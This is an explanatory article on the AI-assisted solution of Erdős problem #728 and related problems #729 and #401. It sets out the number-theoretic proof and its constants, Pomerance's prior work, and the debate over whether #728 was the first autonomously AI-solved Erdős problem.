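To see why, suppose we tried to settle #728 by improving the results about products. The product of k consecutive numbers is a multiple of k!, so if the product divides "2m choose m", then k! does too. But k! has nearly k factors of 2, while "2m choose m" has only as many as there are 1s in m written in binary. For a typical m, about half the binary digits are 1s, or about 0.72 log m of them. If k is larger than this number by any fixed proportion, the product fails to divide "2m choose m" for almost all m.

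For example, m = 500,000 has seven 1s in binary, and 10! has eight factors of 2, so the product does not divide "1,000,000 choose 500,000" for any k from 10 up. Yet "500,014 choose 14" does divide it, as we saw earlier, because dividing by 14! removes the surplus factors.

Because #728 concerns every C, no result about these products could have answered it. An answer required dividing by k! and showing that this leaves at most one high power of each prime to deal with, as Lemma 4 does.

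Letting k grow took much less work, because Pomerance's 2015 estimates already allow it. He showed that two kinds of exception are rare among the numbers m up to x. One is an m that produces few carries in some prime base below 2k. The other is an m for which m + k is divisible by a high power of such a prime. He used the same threshold for "few" and "high", so any other m has enough carries. His bound on the share of m with few carries is

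6k² / x^(1/(5 log 2k)),

and his bound on the share with a high power is

2k / x^(1/(5 + 5 log log x)).

For #728 we have to avoid high powers in all of m + 1, …, m + k, which multiplies the second bound by k. Suppose x has 435 digits, so that log x is about 1,000, and let k be 1,000. Both bounds are still below 0.003%. They tend to zero as x grows if k is any fixed multiple of log x. So Pomerance's 2015 paper and Lemma 4 together prove #728, without any new estimate.

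### Pomerance's reply

Forum participants asked Pomerance about the proof. On January 11, the day before Sothanaphan posted the paper, he replied that a similar result should follow from modifying his 2015 argument and using a lemma identical to Lemma 4. He then worked this out in a five-page note, *Remarks on the middle binomial coefficient*.

It is unclear how much of a hint Pomerance had. Alexeev's Lean file, which contains the lemma, was already public, and Sothanaphan doesn't say whether Pomerance had seen the lemma anywhere before suggesting it. Pomerance did at least know that a proof existed. He also thanks Alexeev, Sothanaphan and Tao, among others, for comments and for pointing out errors, so people who had studied the AI proof had some input into the finished note.

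Tao updated his January posts on March 5, 2026. He wrote that the methods in the AI results had turned out to be "very similar" to those of Pomerance's earlier paper, and that the new note showed how they also solve #728. He still considered the AI solution the first to address the problem explicitly, but he attributed this partly to the problem's original wording, which was poor enough to allow trivial solutions.

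### One theorem for three problems

Tao had also noticed that the argument proves more than Theorem 1 needs, because the counting still works when k is much larger than a multiple of log m. Sothanaphan developed this into a general statement, Theorem 2. It says that there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ for which almost all m have the following property. For every k up to exp(c₁√(log m)), where exp(x) means e to the power x,

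- if p is a prime up to 2k, "2m choose m" has at least c₂ log m / log p more factors of p than "m + k choose k" has, and
- if p is a larger prime, it has at least as many.

Theorem 1 needed only one good m at each scale, chosen for one value of k. Here almost any m works for all the values of k at once, with extra factors of each small prime left over. Sothanaphan gets this by raising the safety margin t for spikes from about log log M to about √(log M), which a typical m still meets.

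Problem #728 follows at once, since no prime appears more often in "m + k choose k" than in "2m choose m".

Problem #729 is whether Erdős's 1968 bound fails when small primes are ignored. More exactly, it is whether, for any C, there are infinitely many a, b and n with a + b > n + C log n such that the denominator of n!/(a!b!) contains only primes below some limit that depends on C.

We can use the same triples as before, but without k!. Dropping it removes at most k/(p − 1) factors of p. If k is c log m, this loss is at most c log m / (p − 1), while there are at least c₂ log m / log p spare factors. Since p − 1 grows much faster than log p, the spare factors make up for the loss for every large enough prime. Sothanaphan's later Theorem 3 allows c₂ to be almost 1/2 for gaps of this size. With c = 10, there are then enough spare factors for every prime from 97 up, so no prime above 89 divides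 the denominator.

In Problem #401, a!b! has to divide n! × 2ⁿ × 3ⁿ × … × pᵣⁿ, where the extra factors use the first r primes. The question is whether the gap can exceed f(r) log n for infinitely many n, where f is some function that grows without limit as r does. It can, for the same triples, because the number of missing factors of each small prime is only some multiple of log n, and the extra factors include each of these primes n times. There are 24 primes up to 89, so with r = 24 the gap can be about 10 log n, and a longer list of primes allows a larger multiple of log n.

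*Problem #729* credits the January 10 solution to Barreto and Price, who used ChatGPT and Aristotle. *Problem #401* describes the January 11 solution as essentially the same construction. The AI systems had therefore settled three Erdős problems in a week using essentially the same mathematics.

The wording of #401 was also unclear, because Erdős and Graham didn't say whether they wanted the large gap for infinitely many n or for all large n. Sothanaphan, using ChatGPT, disproved the version for all large n. His counterexamples are the numbers one less than a power of q, where q is the first prime not on the list. For these n, the gap is at most 2q. For example, if the list is just 2 and 3, q is 5, and the gap is at most 10 when n is 24, 124, 624 and so on.

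### How large can the gap be?

Theorem 2 leaves its constants unspecified. Theorem 3, in the paper's last appendix, makes them explicit. It leads to two statements, each true for almost all m:

- "m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m" for every k up to exp(c√(log m)), if c is below √(log 2), about 0.833.
- The product (m + 1)…(m + k) divides "2m choose m" for every k up to c log m, if c is below 1/(2 log 2), about 0.721.

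Pomerance's note has the same two results. He states the first with c = 0.8 and adds in a remark that any number below √(log 2) would work. He probably had his constants before Sothanaphan did, since Sothanaphan quotes them in the appendix containing Theorem 2, where Sothanaphan's own constants are still unspecified.

The first statement reaches far beyond the gaps that #728 asked about. When m is 10^100, log m is about 230, while exp(0.8√(log m)) is about 187,000. (This only illustrates how the two grow, since a statement about almost all m guarantees nothing at a particular size.)

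#### Counting all the carries

Sothanaphan says that Theorem 3 needed one new idea. The original proof counts only the large digits of m, which make up about a third of its digits in base 3. To get the best constants, he and ChatGPT had to count every carry.

This matters for the product because of the prime 3. For each prime p, the constant c can't exceed the share of digits that carry, multiplied by (p − 1)/log p. If half the digits carry, the limit is 0.72 for p = 2, 0.91 for p = 3 and 1.24 for p = 5, so the prime 2 sets the overall limit. But if we count only a third of the digits in base 3, the limit there drops to 0.61, and this undercount keeps the proof from reaching 0.72.

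When we double a number in base 3, the digit 2 always produces a carry and 0 never does. The digit 1 produces one exactly when it receives one from the previous column. If x is the long-run share of columns with a carry, then

x = 1/3 + x/3,

which gives x = 1/2. The same calculation works for every odd prime, because only the middle digit, (p − 1)/2, depends on the previous column. Sothanaphan and ChatGPT treat the columns as a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before. That lets them bound the share of numbers with unusually few carries.

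Pomerance uses a shortcut to overcome the same obstacle. He reads m in base 27, so that each digit stands for three base-3 digits. Doubling a base-27 digit produces 34/27 carries on average, or about 0.42 per base-3 digit. This is less than the true figure of 0.5, but it gives a limit of 0.76 on c, which is enough because the condition for the prime 2 already keeps c below 0.72.

The constant 1/(2 log 2) is the best possible for the product, by the earlier argument about factors of 2.

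#### Why √(log 2) is only probably the limit

The other constant comes from balancing the chance that a prime near k produces no carries against the number of such primes. In base p, with p close to k, m has about log m / log k digits, and each produces a carry about half the time, so the chance of no carries is about 1 in 2^(log m / log k). There are roughly k / log k primes near k, and a single one without carries can be enough to break the divisibility.

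Suppose k is exp(c√(log m)). Apart from a factor too small to matter, the expected number of these primes without carries is then

exp((c − (log 2)/c) × √(log m)).

This tends to zero when c is below √(log 2) and grows without limit when c is above it. Below the threshold, the argument can be made into a proof, because if the average number of bad primes tends to zero, almost every m must have none. The original proof required at least half the average number of large digits, far more than it needed. To reach √(log 2), the proof must require a much smaller share of the usual number of carries, so that it excludes only numbers with almost no carries.

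Above the threshold, a large average doesn't prove that almost every m has a bad prime, or even that most do. A small fraction of numbers could have enough bad primes to account for the whole average. Ruling that out would require knowing something about how the digits of m in one base relate to its digits in another. The original proof avoided that question by using the union bound. Sothanaphan therefore calls √(log 2) plausibly optimal, and Pomerance writes that he knows of no improvement.

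Pomerance does give a much weaker limit. He argues that if the divisibility holds for almost all m, k must eventually be smaller than any fixed power of m, such as m^0.01. He considers numbers m that have a fixed number of digits in some large prime base p, with every digit below p/2. Adding such an m to itself in base p produces no carries, so p doesn't divide "2m choose m". These m make up at least a fixed share of the numbers of their size.

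He then takes k = p, which doesn't quite work, because k! contains a factor of p that cancels the one in the run. With p = 7 and m = 8, "15 choose 7" is 6,435, which does divide "16 choose 8", or 12,870. Taking k = p − 1 repairs the argument. "14 choose 6" is 3,003, which can't divide 12,870 because it is a multiple of 7 and 12,870 isn't. Even so, nobody has proved what happens in the wide range of k between exp(0.833√(log m)) and the powers of m.

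### Later work without the extra factor

The constant 0.721 is the best possible only when b is half of n. Li (2026) drops that restriction in *Prime-Power Rarefaction and a Density-One Lower Bound for Erdős Problem 400*. He proves that, for almost all n, there are a and b for which a!b! divides n! itself and the gap is nearly 3/(log 12) times log n, or about 1.207 log n. A user called SamKorsky had announced the same bound on the forum a few days earlier. Li used ChatGPT to explore and refine the proof. He cites Pomerance's note as published in the journal *Integers*.

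His construction makes one of the numbers a and b one less than a multiple of a high power of 2, and the other one less than a multiple of a high power of 3. The first then ends in a long string of 1s in binary, and the second in a string of 2s in base 3. For example, 39 is 5 × 8 − 1, which is 100111 in binary. These endings give a and b larger digit sums than usual, which leave fewer factors of the prime in their factorials. Numbers near the middle have no such advantage in general. Li gets the best result by fixing about two thirds of the binary digits of one number and one third of the base-3 digits of the other.

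He also proves that no choice of a and b gives a gap much larger than 1.443 log n. The simple count of factors of 2 given earlier, which adds up the 1s in a and b, allowed gaps up to about twice that. But a and b can't both be mostly 1s unless adding them produces many carries. With this added constraint, the gap is at most the number of carries plus the number of 1s in the gap itself. When n is a million, there are at most 19 carries, so the gap can't exceed 23, compared with 40 under the simple count.

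This shows more precisely when the extra factor k! is needed. It is necessary when C is above about 1.44 and unnecessary when C is below about 1.21. Neither bound affects the solution to #728, which covers every C.

### A new theorem or an overdue exercise?

An expert could arguably have proved this almost at once. Pomerance saw how to prove it when asked. His old estimates needed no improvement, and the missing lemma can be proved in a few lines. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classes #728 among problems that were "open but minor and yielded to known methods". On this view, the AI systems did what a good graduate student might have done after reading the right paper.

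But no one did. Pomerance's 2015 article cites the 1975 paper that poses #728, but for a result on a different question. He had access to the question and nearly all of the answer and, as far as anyone knows, didn't connect them. Ford and Konyagin then worked on other questions from his article and solved a harder one, about how often m divides "2m choose m". It is also easier to see that an old method extends once someone has announced a proof.

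Epoch AI warns that this kind of judgment is difficult, because even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that people had missed. A short proof therefore doesn't show that the problem was easy to solve. For #728, though, lack of attention explains the long wait better than difficulty does. The original wording had trivial answers, and there is no sign that anyone had worked on the problem seriously. If someone had sent Pomerance the repaired version in 2015, he would probably have solved it.

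The theorem was new, but its proof mostly used a known method. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle added the idea of working with "m + k choose k" and the lemma that makes this work. We can't tell whether they arrived at the rest independently. Pomerance's article is on his university web page, and GPT-5.2 Pro may well have learned from it during training. Even then, the model would have had to recognize that an article about a single divisor, m + k, was relevant to a question about factorials, and then supply the step missing from the article.

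## Was this the first Erdős problem solved autonomously by AI?

The theorem can be new without being a first. When Sothanaphan calls #728 the first Erdős problem that AI fully resolved on its own, he needs four things to be true of #728, and not all of them to be true of any earlier AI solution:

- The AI systems solved the whole problem.
- They answered the question Erdős intended, as far as anyone can reconstruct it.
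- No person supplied a mathematical idea.
- Nobody had already published a solution.

Mathematicians were applying some of these conditions before #728. In the discussion that Nguyễn started, Buzzard asked for someone to check the Lean statement of #124. He also wanted to know that the literature contained no solution. If both conditions held, he thought it would be "a very rare event".

### Earlier candidates

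Each of the best-known AI results before January 2026 fails at least one of the four conditions.

| Problem | Date | What AI did | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| #339 and nine others | October 2025 | Found solutions that were already in print | No earlier solution |
| #124 | November 2025 | Proved an easier version | Intended question |
| #1026 | December 2025 | Contributed to a solution | No earlier solution |
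| #897 | December 2025 | Produced a solution | No earlier solution |
| #333 | December 2025 | Produced a solution | No earlier solution |

According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the October results began when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the Erdős Problems site one evening. He typed a problem listed as open into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that had already solved it. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more.

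This was useful to Bloom's site, but it was a literature search. Some OpenAI researchers presented it as much more, and the company faced a backlash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, deleted his post about what GPT-5 had found. The episode helps explain why people on the forum were so wary when Barreto announced his results.

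#124 is the most interesting comparison, because its wording was also defective. Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key assumption in two of them. Without that assumption, the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Suppose a list of whole numbers starts with 1, and each later number is at most one more than the sum of all those before it. Then every positive whole number is a sum of different numbers from the list, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Nobody had noticed the connection until Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem and got a Lean proof within hours.

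Bloom confirmed in Nguyễn's discussion that the proof correctly answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one place. But he put it on the level of a competition problem, and said that the harder version, from a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three co-authors, seemed untouched. He also speculated that Erdős had miswritten the question when he repeated it in two problem collections in 1997.

Someone who counts any question that Erdős put in print could therefore name #124 as the first. That standard doesn't support the claim for #728, whose literal wording has a one-line answer. But the harder version of #124 stayed open after the first proof, while the AI systems followed their first proof of #728 by proving the version that people cared about.

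Aristotle also solved #481 a few days after #124. Bloom said that both were "definitely on the easy end" of the site's problems.

#### The Christmas claim

Barreto's announcement about #333 is the closest precedent for the claim about #728, because he and Price were announcing the same kind of result, reached with almost the same tools. Quanta Magazine quotes him as saying that the problem was "not previously resolved by humans", so his claim already included the condition about earlier work. After withdrawing the claim, he wrote that he had now "fallen for this twice", which he found "quite gut-wrenching".

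*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agent, Aletheia, had already identified #333 as a solved problem. The researchers had run Aletheia on the site's open problems from December 2 to 9 but were holding back the results until they had checked them all.

Feng and colleagues also name #1026 as a problem for which people announced AI-assisted work as new and then found that it was already in the literature. They point out that this rarely happens to human mathematicians, and suggest that it happens with AI because the earlier human solutions were too simple to attract attention. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers #1089, and the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

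A solution can also be hidden outside the research literature. Aletheia found a simple counterexample that settles #397, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. That test could easily have been in a language model's training data.

### How Tao worded it

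Tao's announcement was more careful than Sothanaphan's abstract. Tao called the result a milestone and a sign of "genuine increase in capability", but qualified nearly every part of the claim.

He wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", adding in parentheses "after some feedback from an initial attempt". The feedback was forum users' judgment that the first proof fell short. According to Barreto, it included no mathematical ideas, but a person still had to intervene before the systems reached the final proof.

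Tao also wrote that the solution was "in the spirit of the problem", as the site's community had reconstructed it, which is a weaker claim than that it answers Erdős's question. The four mathematicians who wrote the 1975 paper might have meant something slightly different, and the forum had only a few sentences to go on. If Erdős meant to ask only about small values of C, the published solutions to his 1968 problem already contain the answer, and the AI proof is a stronger theorem about another question. Nobody has found a letter in which he says so, and the forum's reading is more natural, but whether the proof meets the second condition is still a matter of judgment.

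He conceded that the result was absent from the literature only "to the best of our knowledge", and that people had found similar results with similar proofs. The first concession allows for an earlier solution turning up, as happened with #333. The second matters more now that Pomerance has shown that his 2015 method needed little more to prove the theorem.

Tao didn't write that #728 was the first. He wrote that "in most previous cases" someone had later found an earlier solution, which leaves room for exceptions. He also attributed the lack of earlier work on #728 partly to its faulty wording. Mathematicians are unlikely to have published an answer to a question that nobody had properly stated, which makes the fourth condition easier to believe. But it also means that the lack of earlier work is weak evidence that the problem was hard.

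### Counting AI's contributions

Tao started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. According to the list, by early 2026 AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October, mostly by finding old papers. Fully autonomous new solutions were a small minority. They tended to be short and to follow a standard technique, as the solution to #728 does, while the harder or more original results involved more human work.

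This kind of total is easy to misread because, as Adamczewski and Bloom stress, the problems vary greatly in difficulty, importance and the effort people have already put into them. Solving ten forgotten problems may matter less than solving one that specialists have worked on for decades.

A problem's "open" status is also provisional. Feng and colleagues quote a rough definition, by which a problem is open on the site if at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and found none. An AI solution accepted as new can therefore turn out, even years later, not to be the first.

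In a 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao repeated his warning about unreported failures. He also complained that the people who get these results often don't disclose the cost, how much guidance the AI had, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. All four complaints apply to #728, although the forum did a good deal to address the last.

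### What Google DeepMind counted as autonomous

The team led by Google DeepMind did report its failures. Its system, Aletheia, which is built on a version of Gemini called Deep Think, answered prompts for 700 open problems. Aletheia's verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, narrowed the responses to 212 that might be correct, and mathematicians graded those by hand.

| Outcome | Responses |
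|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |
| Correct, but for a reading that Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct, but with a solution already in the literature | 8 |
| New solution to part of a problem | 3 |
| New solution to a whole problem | 2 |

Only the last row counts as "autonomous resolution". Feng and colleagues define this as the AI finding the first correct solution, as far as they can tell, "in a mathematically substantive way". The requirement that the solution be substantive excludes the 50 responses that were valid but missed the point of the question. A proof of #728 using a = b = n would have gone into the same row as those 50.

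The same paper classifies results by other people. It lists #728 as one of eight problems that AI had resolved fully autonomously. The others are #205, #281, #401, #543, #652, #729 and #1051. The list leaves out rediscoveries and includes none of the earlier candidates described above.

This supports Sothanaphan's classification, but not independently, because Barreto is one of the paper's authors. The definition also sets no limit on feedback between attempts, so it doesn't address the hardest question about #728. And the list contains at least one mistake or contradiction, since elsewhere in the paper Feng and colleagues name #281 as a problem whose AI solution turned out to repeat the literature.

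Their own totals kept changing too. They counted as many as nine new solutions before the last round of checks, but the February 2 version has five, including the three partial ones. Quanta Magazine's figure of four presumably comes from a later revision. They say the hardest part of the project, harder than checking the mathematics, was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it answered the intended question.

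### A rival from December

The most serious challenge to the claim that #728 was first is problem #1051, which asks whether certain infinite sums are irrational. Aletheia produced a solution to #1051 during the run that ended on December 9, four weeks before Aristotle finished the proof of #728.

#1051 appears to meet all four conditions. The solution covers the whole problem, the experts accepted that it addressed the intended question, and they found related results but no earlier solution. Aletheia worked from a prompt without a forum telling it that a first attempt had fallen short, so on autonomy it has a slightly better claim than #728. It may also have a better claim to originality. Feng and colleagues write that no previous human argument obviously inspired the solution, although it uses a classical idea, and they tentatively call it an early example of AI resolving a "slightly non-trivial"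 open Erdős problem.

(#652 has the same date and also counts as autonomous on their list, but it follows immediately from published results.)

But the solution to #1051 was not public in early January. The paper describing it is dated January 29 on arXiv, two days after the January 27 version of Sothanaphan's paper. Mathematicians normally credit whoever first makes a result public, and by that rule #728 came first. Feng and colleagues don't dispute this. They say they can confirm the date of their solution to #397, which others also solved, from internal logs, but that they are "content to cede priority".

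It is also debatable when the AI's answer to #1051 should count as a solution. In December it was one of 212 promising responses, most of them wrong, and nobody knew it was correct until experts had read it. The proof of #728 came with a Lean check, so it was immediately clear that the proof was correct, and people only had to decide whether it proved the right theorem and whether it was new.

An AI system had probably produced a full and original solution to another open Erdős problem before #728. But #728 was the first for which people knew about such a solution, examined it in public and agreed that it met the conditions. Sothanaphan's abstract claims only this much, because it uses the phrase "regarded as", while headlines that drop the phrase claim that no AI system had produced such a solution earlier.

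### Should #728 have the label at all?

Even if no earlier solution qualifies, a sceptic could argue that #728 doesn't either. People repaired the question, the method was already known, and nobody has said how many other problems the same tools failed to solve.

The argument about the repair is the strongest of these. Deciding which version of a question is worth answering is part of the research, and here people made the decisive correction after seeing the AI's output. According to Google DeepMind's page, the site was still displaying a trivial version of the problem after Barreto had the full result, so someone who relied on the site alone would not have known what to prove.

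But the same is true of many problems that people solve. A doctoral student whose supervisor says "you have proved the easy case, now try the general one" still gets credit for the general proof. The Aletheia results also suggest that current systems need this kind of help quite often, since 50 of its 63 correct responses answered the wrong question. In one case, Aletheia solved #75, a far from trivial problem, exactly as Erdős had written it, but Feng and colleagues left it out of their total after outside experts explained that his formulation was flawed. If people have to decide what the question is in so many cases, it seems better to say so openly, as Tao did, than to reserve "autonomous" for problems that happened to have clear wording.

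Barreto himself agrees with the critics about the method. In the paper by Feng and colleagues, he stresses that the arguments for #728 and three other problems closely follow earlier human ones. The paper adds that the solutions to #728, #729 and #401 "appear inspired by previous work of Pomerance". The team also worries about "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without identifying the source. They could check Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs that it had copied a published solution, but nobody has published a similar record for #728.

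If GPT-5.2 Pro did adapt Pomerance's article, it should have credited him, and the result is less original than it first looked. That wouldn't make the solution less autonomous, because most human proofs adapt somebody else's method, and the person who adapts it has still solved the problem. The label would be wrong only if the earlier work already contained the solution, and Pomerance's article lacks the step that turns his results into an answer to #728. Feng and colleagues think it "highly plausible" that people had found the surviving AI solutions years ago and not bothered to publish them. That can't be tested, and the solutions would still meet the condition that nobody had published one before.

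The unreported failures matter least for this claim, since being first requires only one success. They would matter if picking out the good answer had taken mathematical skill, because the person choosing would then have done some of the work. Experts had to make that choice for Aletheia, but Lean could reject the bad proofs of #728 without them.

The failures do matter for interpreting the success. Aletheia fully solved 2 of 700 problems, about 0.3%, and its developers say that the right expert could easily have settled any of the questions it answered. When the news about #728 came out in January, AI systems could not solve open problems on demand.

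### What AI has solved since

By the end of January, people had announced an AI solution to #281 as new and then found that it wasn't, so such claims could still easily be overturned. If the same had happened to #728, another problem on the list would have been called the first. The solutions to #729 and #401 use much the same argument, so they might well have turned out not to be new either.

The later results are harder to dismiss. Price's solution to #1196 in April answered a question specialists had worked on and led to a joint paper. A user on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196* lists the paper's eight authors, who include Price, Barreto, Alexeev, Lichtman and Tao. Sothanaphan had to write up #728 with only ChatGPT's help.

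On May 20, an internal OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, #90 on the site, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than n. The model found a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. OpenAI (2026) cites a 2005 book that calls the problem possibly the best known in combinatorial geometry. eWeek reports that OpenAI had not built the model for mathematics and was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems when it found the proof.

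The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that," he added, in a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes. Those previous proofs include the one for #728. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solutions to #90 and two other famous problems, #146 and #183, a watershed for AI in mathematical research.

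#### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test to avoid the doubts about results like #728. Bloom chose the 68 problems in advance and included only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each has a fixed Lean statement, so nobody can change the question after seeing an answer. A model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access or human help, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. The comparator tool then checks any proof the model submits.

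Epoch AI published the first scores on September 1, 2026.

| Model | Problems solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra disproved #74 for $218 and proved #126 for $247, taking about 15 hours on each. When Epoch AI ran it again with larger budgets and different setups, it also solved #1, #548 and #571. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Both totals include the failed attempts, but that information is missing for #728.

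A model that scored zero here might still have been able to solve #728. Bloom estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the standard he required, and #728, which Pomerance could answer with a short addition to an old paper, would not have met that standard. The models also had to write the whole proof in Lean themselves, whereas Barreto used a separate system for that.

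According to Epoch AI's page for the test, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. That is a quarter of the problems Bloom had picked as the hardest and most interesting, solved within about three months. Many of the solutions came in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs in October. The count includes solutions from outside the test, with no fixed budget, so it is not a score for any one model.

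Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes as arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Less than eleven months earlier, forum members had argued over whether AI could take credit for solving #728, a question about factorials.
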